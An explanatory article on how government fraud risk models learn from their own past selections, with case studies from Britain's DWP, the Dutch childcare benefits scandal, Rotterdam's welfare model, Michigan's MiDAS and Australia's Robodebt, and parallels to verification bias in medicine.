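# Fraud risk scores and the feedback loops of targeted investigation

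## Fraud risk scores and where their labels come from

A fraud risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a person, benefit claim, tax return or visa application, and it should rise with the chance of fraud. Public bodies use these scores because they can investigate only a small share of their cases. An immigration service, for example, cannot interview every couple who applies on the basis of marriage. Public bodies rank cases by score, then usually set a threshold and flag the cases above it for investigation.

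The model learns from past cases how to rank claims. Developers collect old claims, each with the details the office held at the time and a label, "fraud" or "no fraud", and adjust the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. In fraud work, the labels nearly always come from investigators, who record findings on cases that someone has selected for them. The Dutch city of Rotterdam built its welfare model from files of this kind. If an agency trains its next model on findings from cases the last model flagged, it creates a feedback loop, in which a model's selections produce the labels that shape its later selections.

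New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model that is meant to identify the requests at higher risk of fraud, according to its *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances*. DWP began using the model in 2021-22 and trained it on historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The training data therefore included earlier suspicions of fraud. A caseworker reviews each claim the model flags, the same article reports. By October 2025 DWP had deployed this one machine learning model and was developing and testing four others, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In November 2026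 it was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation, and what proportion investigators had upheld. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave neither figure, saying that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because a model could still pass claims to a caseworker, who then refers some of them. The caseworker could discard bad flags, but would see claims that the model ranked low only if they arrived by another route, such as a tip-off. The human step would therefore do little to widen the set of claims that are ever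 labelled.

### The row the agency sees

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent. It flags and investigates 400 claims and finds fraud in 100. Assume, generously, that its investigators always reach the right answer.

| | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 9,200 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

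The base rate is the share of all claims, examined or not, that are truly fraudulent (500 in 10,000, or 5%). The hit rate is the share of investigated cases in which the agency records fraud (100 in 400, or 25%). The miss rate is the share of all truly fraudulent claims that the agency never flagged (400 in 500, or 80%). Although this agency misses most fraud, it finds fraud five times as often as it would if it investigated claims at random.

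The agency, however, has only the top row of this table and the total of 10,000. If the bottom row held 20 frauds instead of 400, the miss rate would be 17%; if it held 2,000, the miss rate would be 95%. The top row would be the same in all three cases, with a hit rate of 25%. Machine learning researchers call this situation "selective labels", because labels exist only for the cases that were previously selected for examination.

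To train its next model, the agency has to decide how to treat the 9,600 claims that nobody investigated. It can leave them out, but then a quarter of the training cases are frauds, when the true rate is 5%. If it instead labels them all "no fraud", frauds make up only 1% of the training data and 400 real frauds are mislabeled.

Medical studies often treat a patient without a laboratory result as free of the disease. Chang and Wiens (2024) cite several examples in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* and propose a method to address the problem. If doctors test one group less often than another with the same symptoms, a model trained on those records will underestimate the less-tested group's risk and may recommend even fewer tests for its members. Training only on tested patients avoids these false negatives, but Chang and Wiens note that it can discard much of the data and may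 produce a model that does not generalize to untested people.

The simplest way to learn about the bottom row is to investigate some of its claims at random. A random check is an investigation of a case chosen by chance with a known probability. If the agency draws 480 of the 9,600 unflagged claims by lot, or one in twenty, it should find about 20 frauds. Each drawn claim represents twenty, so the agency would estimate 400 frauds in the whole row. In about 95 out of 100 such samples, chance would put the count between 12 and 28, and the estimated miss rate between 71% and 85%. That range is wide for 480 investigations, but narrow enough to rule out both the 17% and the 95% that the top row alone could not exclude.

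Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews a random sample of benefit claims every year, separately from its fraud investigations. For the 2025-26 estimates, a specialist team reviewed 3,998 randomly selected Universal Credit claims, or 0.07% of the claimants, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). The note warns against comparing the results with investigation figures, partly because the sample covers both detected and undetected fraud, while investigations cover only cases "identified and selected for action".

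DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports overpayments in 21 of every 100 Universal Credit claims. The 21 include honest mistakes by claimants and mistakes by the department, so they don't give the base rate of fraud. Overpayments came to 8.5% of Universal Credit spending and fraud to 6.8%, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), but these are shares of spending, not of claims. In these statistics, a suspicion of intent is enough for an overpayment to count as fraud. Random selection determines which claims are reviewed, but the labels still depend on what the reviewer records.

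British public bodies detected £9.7 billion of fraud and error in 2022-23, out of an estimated total of £51.3 billion to £81.0 billion, according to a cross-government estimate summarised in Civil Service World's *Cross-government report shows quadrupling of detected fraud and error in two years*. The estimate includes tax and welfare but excludes Covid schemes. By value, public bodies detected between 12% and 19% of the estimated total, so most of it went undetected. This figure combines fraud with error and covers every means of detection, so it is not the miss rate of any particular model.

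### Why payment-card fraud is different

Much of the commercial experience with fraud models comes from banks, and it transfers to welfare less well than one might expect. When a bank scores a card payment and approves it, the bank usually learns whether the payment was fraudulent without having to investigate, because cardholders dispute purchases they don't recognize on their statements. If no complaint comes, the bank can fairly safely record the payment as legitimate. When the bank blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent unless someone contacts the cardholder to ask.

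Applications for new bank accounts follow the same pattern. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied more than 500,000 applications submitted to a large retail bank over eight months, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A bank can eventually learn whether an account it opened was fraudulent, but it cannot learn this about an application it refused. Pombal and colleagues add that banks commonly treat refused applications as confirmed fraud when they train later models. Honest applicants rejected because of one model's score are therefore labelled as fraudsters in the next model's training data.

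A benefits agency knows how many of its flags led to a finding of fraud, but not how many frauds it let through. Nobody else receives a statement showing a claimant's undeclared earnings, so a wrongly paid claim can run for years without a complaint, and only an investigation can reveal it. A bank knows how many frauds it let through, but not how many of its blocks were right. Neither can calculate its miss rate from its own records, because that requires the number of frauds among both flagged and unflagged cases. To get the missing data, the bank would have to approve a few payments it believes are fraudulent and bear the losses, while the agency would have to investigate some people it has no reason to suspect.

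### From verification bias to selective labels

Doctors encountered the benefits version of the problem decades before fraud models existed. Many diseases have a cheap test and a definitive one, which may be a biopsy or a tube threaded into the heart. Patients with a bad result on the cheap test go on to have the definitive one, and most of the others don't. Anyone who evaluates the cheap test using only patients with a definitive answer is therefore using a sample that the cheap test helped select. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this in 1978 as work-up bias. Begg and Greenes published a method of correcting for it in 1983 under the name now commonly used, verification bias.

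Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical case. Of 500 people who have a scan for cancer, 100 have an abnormal result. Of these, 75 agree to a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have the disease. Among the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of them have the disease. Going by the biopsies alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. (Sensitivity is the share of the sick whom a test catches, or one minus the miss rate.)

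The Begg and Greenes correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of the biopsied people with abnormal scans had cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and the miss rate rises from an apparent 9% to 43%.

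This calculation depends on two conditions, and a fraud agency may well fail both. First, nothing except the scan result can have influenced who had a biopsy. In a benefits office, tip-offs and inspectors' hunches also influence who is investigated. Second, enough people with normal scans must have had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers show that a few patients can change the result substantially. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%; with one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. An agency that never investigates unflagged claims has no second group to scale up, so it cannot make the correction.

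For a long time medical researchers overlooked the bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had the bias without the investigators noticing. It also cites a review that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem under another name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Their main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the records cannot directly show how a model would have done with the people whom judges kept in jail. As with the bank, the outcome is hidden for the cases the decision-maker thought worst. Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed using the differences between decision-makers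 to compare human and machine judgement despite these missing outcomes. The problem has persisted as AI systems have become more capable. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes it as one of evaluating a new system on data that the old way of deciding produced. It also affects AI monitors, which are models or classifiers that read another AI system's outputs or actions and flag those that look harmful or unauthorised. If people review only what the monitor flagged, the harmful outputs it missed leave no labels to count or train on.

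A recent medical experiment illustrates how badly a model can perform outside the cases that supplied its labels. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would go on to have a stent or a bypass. They used only emergency patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among catheterised patients the models did well, scoring between 0.740 and 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among untested patients, the same models did worse than chance at predicting serious cardiac events in the next 30 days, scoring between 0.381 and 0.478.

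Some of that drop might come from the change of outcome, since untested patients have no arterial findings to predict. But models that Schubert and colleagues trained on kinds of heart attack that do show up on an electrocardiogram still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole drop. They attribute it to how doctors choose patients for catheterisation. A patient with a normal-looking trace is sent for the procedure only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and a fair number of those patients prove to be ill. A model trained on the traces without the symptoms then learns to associate normal-looking traces with illness. Something similar could happen with benefit claims if inspectors open ordinary-looking files only after tip-offs that are missing from the model's data, although this is an inference from hospital data and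 simulations that included no fraud cases.

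## How suspicion is recorded as fraud

In the example of the 10,000 claims, investigators always reached the right answer. Suppose instead that the agency still flags 400 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, but its staff also record fraud against 60 flagged claimants who made an honest mistake on a form and 30 who never answered a letter. The hit rate rises from 25% to 47.5%, although the agency has caught no more fraudsters. The agency then trains its next model on 190 claims labelled as fraud, 90 of which were not fraudulent.

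Random labelling errors would mostly make the model worse at telling fraud from honest claims. But people who misread forms or miss letters may have other traits in common, such as a poor command of the language, and if staff label their mistakes as fraud, a model can learn to treat those traits as signs of fraud. Testing the model on held-back cases won't reveal this if the same staff labelled those cases in the same way.

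### The Dutch model and its training data

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so parents may have to return money. From 2011 the government pursued fraud in this scheme ever more harshly, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), and the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. The affair became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet fell the next month.

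Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits agency and then part of the tax authority, rushed a risk model into use in April 2013 after a criminal gang had collected benefits in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria. Managers decided on 25 April to speed up work on the model and signed a contract with the consultancy Deloitte the next day. They planned to develop and test it over the following weekend and use it immediately afterwards. This timetable comes from *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), the record of a hearing in a second parliamentary inquiry, held by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

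The model scored claims for childcare and housing benefit every month until November 2019. It compared new applications and changes with past examples of correct and incorrect ones, using indicators such as income, debts to the agency and the distance between home and nursery. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.05, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

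The model predicted which applications were incorrect, and an incorrect application need not be fraudulent. Koemans, a Deloitte manager who had worked on the model, told the inquiry under oath that the data could not be used to separate mistakes from fraud, and that everyone involved knew this. A high score meant that an application resembled others that staff had judged incorrect.

At first the training examples came mainly from applications that staff had reviewed by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the agency later added applications the model had flagged, along with some drawn at random. Koemans testified that each month the team added new training cases to the old ones and estimated a new model. Official documents therefore establish that the Dutch model learned from its own selections.

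They do not establish how much this changed who was flagged. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), its study of what happened to people after selection, Dienst Toeslagen says it can no longer reconstruct whether the model selected people rightly. The agency also kept no records of the model's training before March 2016, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the investigation of the affair by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

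### Nationality as an indicator

One indicator recorded whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised the score. Dual nationals counted as Dutch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed from the agency's files that the childcare model used this indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority said its use began in 2013. The regulator ruled the practice discriminatory, and also unlawful because the agency had less intrusive options. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its privacy violations in the affair, according to the tax publisher Nextens.

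A second indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number, used to show how long they had been in the country. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) that this indicator was linked to nationality. It also reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those staff reviewed.

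According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, people of foreign descent had odds of selection by the model (the number selected divided by the number not selected) that were 8.39 times those of other people in 2014 and 5.74 times in 2018. These ratios reflect all the indicators combined, so they do not isolate the effect of the nationality question.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls the system a "discriminatory loop". But the weight of the nationality indicator fell over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The agency dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing model after April 2019, once it had lost most of its predictive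 value. Retraining weakened this indicator, but it is unknown whether it strengthened others, such as low income.

### Small errors, intent and the register of suspects

Until the end of 2019, the agency applied the law strictly. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote in 2022 that staff could stop the childcare benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or a parent had left a small part of the compulsory personal contribution unpaid. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract could cost a family everything it had received. Careless parents and parents who had invented a child would then both have supplied examples of incorrect applications.

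The agency had a separate label for bad faith, "intent or gross negligence", which barred parents from repaying in instalments. But it did not always examine intent before applying that label. Amnesty found that the agency applied it by default to parents already labelled as fraudsters if they had to repay more than €3,000. Dienst Toeslagen's study refers less specifically to periods when a debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. Low-income families received more benefit, so they had more to repay. A small error by a poor family could therefore lead to a record of intent when the same error by a richer family would not.

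The number of "frauds" among the model's selections depends heavily on which record one counts. The figures below come from the agency's analysis of the claims its staff reviewed.

| Outcome after selection by the model | Housing benefit | Childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims selected | 66,828 | 26,054 |
| Benefit reduced or stopped | 60–70% | 60–70% |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 612 (0.9%) | 3,085 (11.8%) |
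| Fine | 34 (0.05%) | 136 (0.5%) |

A manager would report a hit rate above 60% by counting reductions, but less than 1% by counting fines. None of these rows gives the true share of fraud. The first mixes fraud with error and missing papers, the debt rule inflates the second, and the number of fines depends on how willing the agency is to impose them.

The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraudsters, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It held risk signals, which are suspicions that somebody thought worth recording. The authority shut it down on 27 February 2020 because its use broke data protection law. According to Equinet, the odds of being listed were 5.25 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 3.90 times as high in 2018.

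The link between the register and the model appears weak. Dienst Toeslagen examined 1,200 files that the model had selected and 1,200 selected in other ways. Within a year of the review, the agency had entered 28 people from the first group in the FSV and 34 from the second. The register is also not among the sources of training examples that the ministry described. If an agency did train a model on such a list, the model would learn to predict whom officials suspect, and the list contains no outcomes that could show whether those suspicions were correct.

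Reviewers could also mark a person for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change by that person straight to manual review. They did so in 447 of the 1,200 model files, and their instructions had no firm rule for when to do it. One review could therefore lead to several more, regardless of the person's later risk scores.

### When nobody replies

When reviewers found something wrong, they wrote to the applicant to ask for documents. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that the agency wrongly corrected the benefit if the documents did not arrive or if the agency failed to file them properly. The file then recorded the application as incorrect, even though the documents might have been lost in the post or misfiled by the agency.

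In the agency's study, staff had sent a letter asking for information in 871 of the 1,200 model files. They received no reply or an incomplete one in 407 of these (47%), and sent a reminder in only 115 of the 407. In some work processes the agency stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder, although the law required it to wait until the deadline in the reminder had passed. The researchers had deliberately drawn equal numbers of files with different outcomes, so these percentages may not hold for all 93,000 selected claims. They still show that silence was common and that the agency seldom made much effort to find out the reason for it. American tax auditors face a similar difficulty when taxpayers do not answer audit letters.

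Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, relied on the same presumption. The welfare agency took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them by 26 and treated the result as income for each fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in half a year of work, then claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits. Nearly a million people received notices telling them to prove they owed nothing or pay, according to *The Shakedown State* (2022) by EPIC, an American privacy organisation. The government later promised to refund 381,000 wrongly issued debts. Until then, anyone who lacked old payslips or paid just to end the matter had a record that looked like a confirmed overpayment.

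### Findings overturned on appeal

The roughly 93,000 Dutch selections led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. In the sample of 1,200 model files, 102 applicants had objected or asked for a revision, and the agency had agreed with 65 of them (64%). The share of wrong decisions may be lower among uncontested files, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to object. But the lack of an objection is poor evidence that a decision was right. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked which information was false or missing often got no answer, which made it hard to object. For similar reasons, the lack of a challenge to a visa refusal is weak evidence that the refusal was right.

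When a parent's objection succeeds, the agency corrects the benefit, but the error stays in the model's training data unless somebody also finds the training example and changes its label. The ministry does not mention this step in its account of how the agency trained the model. The team estimated a new model every month, so an objection that took longer than that could succeed after the error had already affected a model. Redress through the national recovery operation certainly came too late to correct the model, because the operation began in 2020 and the model had made its last selections in November 2019.

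The agency seems to have recognised the problem. When it began work on a replacement model in 2020, it judged it undesirable to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. Parliament appointed rapporteurs to monitor "polluted data" in government systems, and their later findings appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op verslag van de rapporteurs* (2023).

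### How much of the harm came from the model

The model selected just over 80,000 people, and the recovery operation has recognised about 5,500 of them, or 7%, as victims of the scandal. This overlap does not establish whether selection caused the harm. Parents also came under investigation when the tax authority investigated whole childcare agencies suspected of organised fraud. Amnesty International describes the model as a "small but important" part of the affair.

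Dienst Toeslagen examined whether people selected by the model fared worse afterwards than people selected in other ways. For childcare, the comparison group was parents the agency had selected because they received large benefits. Excluding a group that the researchers had chosen because its members were recognised victims, 146 of 500 parents selected by the model were victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Because the agency was investigating its own conduct, two outside professors checked the design and results.

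On this evidence, the model helped decide which parents were scrutinised, and harsh rules then did the damage. This does not clear the model, because if it sent a disproportionate number of poor and foreign parents into a harsh process, they bore a disproportionate share of the damage, even if reviewers treated every parent alike. In its 2024 report for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the second inquiry criticised the model for having no statistical correction for bias and held that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma, according to Dienst Toeslagen's summary. The inquiry also blamed the lower house itself for driving the hard line on fraud.

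### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

In 2013 the American state of Michigan introduced MiDAS, an automated system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud. According to Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years and demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. No human was involved, whereas the Dutch agency had someone open the file. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy.

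MiDAS could go wrong at almost every step between flagging a case and finding fraud. It used incomplete data, made faulty calculations, and did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. Gilman adds that the design of its computer-generated notices led people to admit fraud without meaning to, so even an apparent confession could be a false label.

If Michigan had trained a new model on these findings, 93 of every 100 fraud examples would have been false at the audit's error rate. The model would probably have learned what triggered MiDAS, such as gaps in the records, rather than what fraud looks like. It could still have scored very well in tests, because MiDAS would have labelled the test cases too. This is an inference, since Gilman describes no such training. The recorded hit rate would also have been useless as a measure of accuracy, because when a flag automatically becomes a finding,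 the hit rate approaches 100% however poor the flags are.

California came close to recording suspicion as fraud in December 2020. Its employment agency hired a company to screen 10 million unemployment claims, and the company's software flagged 1.1 million as suspicious. The agency stopped payment on all 1.1 million without notice. EPIC reports that a team appointed by the governor later found at least 600,000 of them to be legitimate, so the software was wrong about more than half of the claims it flagged.

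### The reply that a human always decides

Agencies that use risk models often answer such cases by saying that their staff make the decisions. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote in 2022 that the Dutch model made no decisions about benefits and that employees "always" did. The reviewers also did not know a claim's risk score or why it had been selected. Withholding this information is a real safeguard, because examiners who see a score may rely on it too heavily. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) counts such overreliance among the "predictable features of how people make decisions under pressure". Britain's DWP has also tried blind review.

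Even when the score is hidden, reviewers can tell that someone selected the file. A reviewer who assumes that every file was chosen for a reason may search harder for a fault, and under strict rules a determined search would often find one. Dienst Toeslagen's comparison is only a partial test of this. Employees who had not handled the model's cases went through all 2,400 files and recorded each step that the original reviewers had taken. They found few differences, and some favoured the people the model had selected. For example, reviewers had telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the 1,200 model files, against 83 of the others. The largest difference was unfavourable to the selected people, with reviewers attaching the "deviating treatment" mark in 39% of the model's childcare files and 31% of the comparison files. The gap was wider for housing benefit, at 36% against 15%,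 but the researchers concluded that this comparison group was unsuitable, partly because the agency had often checked its members shortly before.

The agency regarded people in both groups as high-risk. The study can therefore show that reviewers treated the model's flags much like other flags, but not how they would have treated the same files without any flag. To measure that, an agency would have to give identical files to different reviewers and tell a randomly chosen half that the file had been flagged. Showing some reviewers a high score and others a low one for the same file would measure the effect of the score itself.

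Even a reviewer with perfect judgement could not have prevented some of the harm, because selecting a new application for review delayed its first payment by a month and sometimes several. That delay could put a family in financial trouble before anyone had found a mistake. Reviewers also had little discretion, because under a strict reading of the law, small omissions were grounds for repayment.

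In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën corrected what it had told parliament four months earlier, saying that a screening team that assessed signals of abuse had received the model's risk scores. The team could pass the scores on to fraud teams, to investigators of organised fraud and to the unit that carried out manual reviews. A reviewer might therefore have seen the score in some cases, and a finding that agreed with it would not be independent evidence that the model was right.

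## How past selection shapes the training data

A model trained on Dutch reviewers' findings could have gone wrong even if the reviewers had judged every claim correctly, because the people an office investigates differ from the people it leaves alone. This is easiest to see in Rotterdam, where outsiders have examined the welfare model's code, the finished model and its training data. *Methodology*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, explains how the group obtained all three. The city released the code and, after long negotiations, the model. It refused to release the training data, but accidentally left it in the source code of a file of charts.

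### The Rotterdam model and its data

About 30,000 people receive welfare benefits from Rotterdam. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a model it had first built with the consultancy Accenture. Each year it typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest risk scores, though it could skip those it had checked recently. From 2018 on, the city investigated thousands of people because of their high scores, and hundreds lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

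The version the journalists examined, which the city used in 2020 and 2021, calculated each score from 315 inputs. They included age, sex, neighbourhood and language skills, and 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree uses up to nine questions, such as whether a person is female, to sort people into groups, and gives each group a value. The training software uses a method called gradient boosting, which builds the trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The model combines the trees' values into a score between 0 and 1.

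Rotterdam trained the model's decision trees on data from 12,707 people whom it had already investigated. The city redeveloped the model every year to include the latest findings, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its public description in the Algorithm Register. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team counted a violation whenever an investigation led the city to reclaim money, adjust the benefit or stop it. The team chose not to predict deliberate fraud because the files could not always establish intent, so "fraud" in Rotterdam's data means any recorded violation, including an honest mistake.

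*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes another Dutch welfare model, which labeled people positive if they had received a repayment claim and treated everyone else as lawful. Rotterdam left uninvestigated people out of its training data, so its model depended on how the city chose whom to investigate.

Rotterdam told Lighthouse that until 2021 it invited people for interviews by random sample, by themed investigation and by risk score. A themed investigation covers one kind of recipient, such as all the men in a postcode, and the theme changed from year to year. Findings from all three routes went into the training data. Lighthouse also lists anonymous tips as a route, and they seem to have been important in the older files. The project team wrote in 2018 that nearly all investigations began with a signal, such as a tip from a resident or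 a report of on-the-books income.

The rate of violations differed between these routes. By the project team's count, themed investigations found violations in 27% of 3,957 cases involving men living alone and 25% of 1,013 cases involving women lodging with others. In the training data for the version the team tested in 2017, the share was 50%. Lighthouse reports that about half of the people in the later version's training data were labelled as violators, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had picked at random.

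### What the model learns and what the city wants

Write P(A | B) for the probability of A among cases where B holds. The city wants to know P(fraud | features), the chance that a recipient with certain recorded features is in violation. Its training data can only show P(fraud | features, investigated), the same chance among people it investigated. A standard rule of probability connects the two:

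P(fraud | features, investigated) = P(fraud | features) × P(investigated | features, fraud) ÷ P(investigated | features)

The last two terms cancel if violators and non-violators with the same recorded features are equally likely to be investigated. The model then learns the right relation between those features and violations, provided the city has investigated enough people who have them.

In Rotterdam, a random sample contains 21 violators for every 79 other people, while the training data contain about equal numbers of each. A violator was therefore nearly four times as likely as a non-violator to end up in the training data. This estimate is rough because the city's random samples gave different violation rates. The rate was 31% in one sample of 101 cases and 16% in roughly the first 1,000 cases of another, which was confined to one part of the city. The multiple would be a little over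 two using the first rate and about five using the second.

Overrepresentation alone doesn't necessarily change who gets flagged. If the multiple were the same for every combination of features, it would raise everyone's score but leave the ranking unchanged, so the city would still investigate the same 1,000 people. The city could then correct the level of the scores using the rate from a random sample. The ranking goes wrong when the multiple differs between groups or when a group has too few cases to learn from.

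### When a group is missing

Suppose a city chooses whom to investigate by age alone and never checks anyone under 30. It finds violations among 10% of people in their sixties, 15% in their fifties, 20% in their forties and 25% in their thirties. These rates are correct. A decision tree trained on them has no cases under 30, so it predicts 25% for a 22-year-old, the same as for a 35-year-old. A model that fits a straight line would continue the trend and predict 30% for people in their twenties. If their true rate is 10%, both models would send investigators to the wrong group, and a test on held-back cases would not reveal the mistake because those cases include nobody under 30.

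*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) simulates a milder form of this problem.

That paper builds a training set from Dutch census records by sampling 75% of the married people and 25% of the unmarried. Both groups remain in the data, so a model can still learn about each, though less precisely about the unmarried.

People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have included about 880 of them, but the actual set included only 52. Age was still the most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next. When Lighthouse changed only people's ages, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, and younger people scored higher.

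Fifty-two people are too few to estimate the violation rate among the young reliably. If the true rate were 20%, a random group of 52 would usually contain 5 to 16 violators, or 10% to 31%. With 880 people, the range would narrow to about 17% to 23%. The trees also split people by other features, so a prediction about young mothers, for example, might rest on a handful of cases.

*Inside the Suspicion Machine* concludes that the model drew its link between youth and fraud from this tiny sample, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Scores fell with age across the whole range, and the training data included more than 12,000 older people, so the model may have learned a pattern from people in their thirties and forties and extended it to the youngest. That pattern could be wrong for a 22-year-old even if it is accurate for the people it came from.

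Removing ethically doubtful inputs would not solve this. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out an independent commission's advice on which inputs a city may use to select people for re-examination. The commission accepted age and rejected sex and number of children. Age may well be a legitimate input, but Rotterdam had little data on young people.

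### When the reason for a check is missing

Tips cause a different problem, because they carry information that the model may never receive. Lighthouse illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which tips bring in more women than men. Suppose a city has 1,000 male and 1,000 female recipients, and 20% of each are in violation. The city investigates 200 men chosen at random and 200 women reported by neighbours, who are often right.

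| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True violations | 200 | 200 |
| Investigated | 200, by lot | 200, after tips |
| Violations found | 40 | 120 |
| Rate in the training data | 20% | 60% |

A model trained on sex but not on the tips will predict that women are three times as likely as men to be in violation, although the true rates are equal. The data include both sexes, and every label is correct. Collecting ten times as many cases in the same way would only make the estimate of this false difference more precise. Cases held back for testing would also appear to confirm it, since 60% of the women among them would be violators.

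The city could record the tips and give them to the model as an input. The model would then correctly learn that 60% of reported women are in violation. But the city has investigated no unreported women, so the model would have to extrapolate their rate, as it did for people under 30.

Lighthouse did not know which groups entered Rotterdam's data through tips, but the project team's figures show that the routes into the data differed by sex. The team's themed investigations of people living alone or lodging with others covered 6,358 men and 1,013 women, and only about a quarter of these cases produced a violation. If women more often entered through tips, they would have looked riskier in the data than they were. In the 2017 test, however, women made up 53% of all recipients but 44% of the high-scoring group, so the version tested did not flag women more often than men overall.

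*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Dutch welfare institutions had long treated single migrant mothers with suspicion, and that the model continued this suspicion. Such a history makes it plausible that officials investigated these mothers more readily. But the paper's evidence concerns past policy and the choice of inputs, so it cannot establish how officials selected the people in the training data.

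The city's attention to a person may also have distorted the data. In the 2017 version, nearly all of the nine dominant inputs recorded dealings with the city, such as appointments in the past year and earlier investigations. Everyone in the high-scoring test group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 41% of all recipients, although an entry could be just a report. The project team asked whether people with frequent contact committed more violations or were only more likely to be caught. It also warned that the model could develop a self-reinforcing loop.

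One of the team's own choices made people who had been investigated more often more likely to be labelled as having a violation. If someone had been through several investigations, the early laboratory data used the first one that had found a violation. Suppose each check independently has a 20% chance of finding a violation. A person checked once then has a 20% chance of getting a violation label, while a person checked three times has a 49% chance, even though both are equally risky at each check.

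An investigation can also alter the record that a model uses to predict the investigation's outcome. In an early Rotterdam model, people registered in Suriname or in Breda, another Dutch city, appeared especially likely to be in violation. The city would never have granted them benefits had it known they lived elsewhere, so investigators had almost certainly entered the true address afterwards. The team solved this with a script that reconstructed each file as it stood just before the investigation, but the script could not add people whom the city had never investigated.

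### Accuracy in the laboratory and in practice

The project team tested its models on past investigations held back from training. Of the 500 people scored highest by one of the best models, 90% were violators, compared with 49% in the data as a whole. The team cautioned that these results would not carry over to practice, because the past cases were not representative of current recipients.

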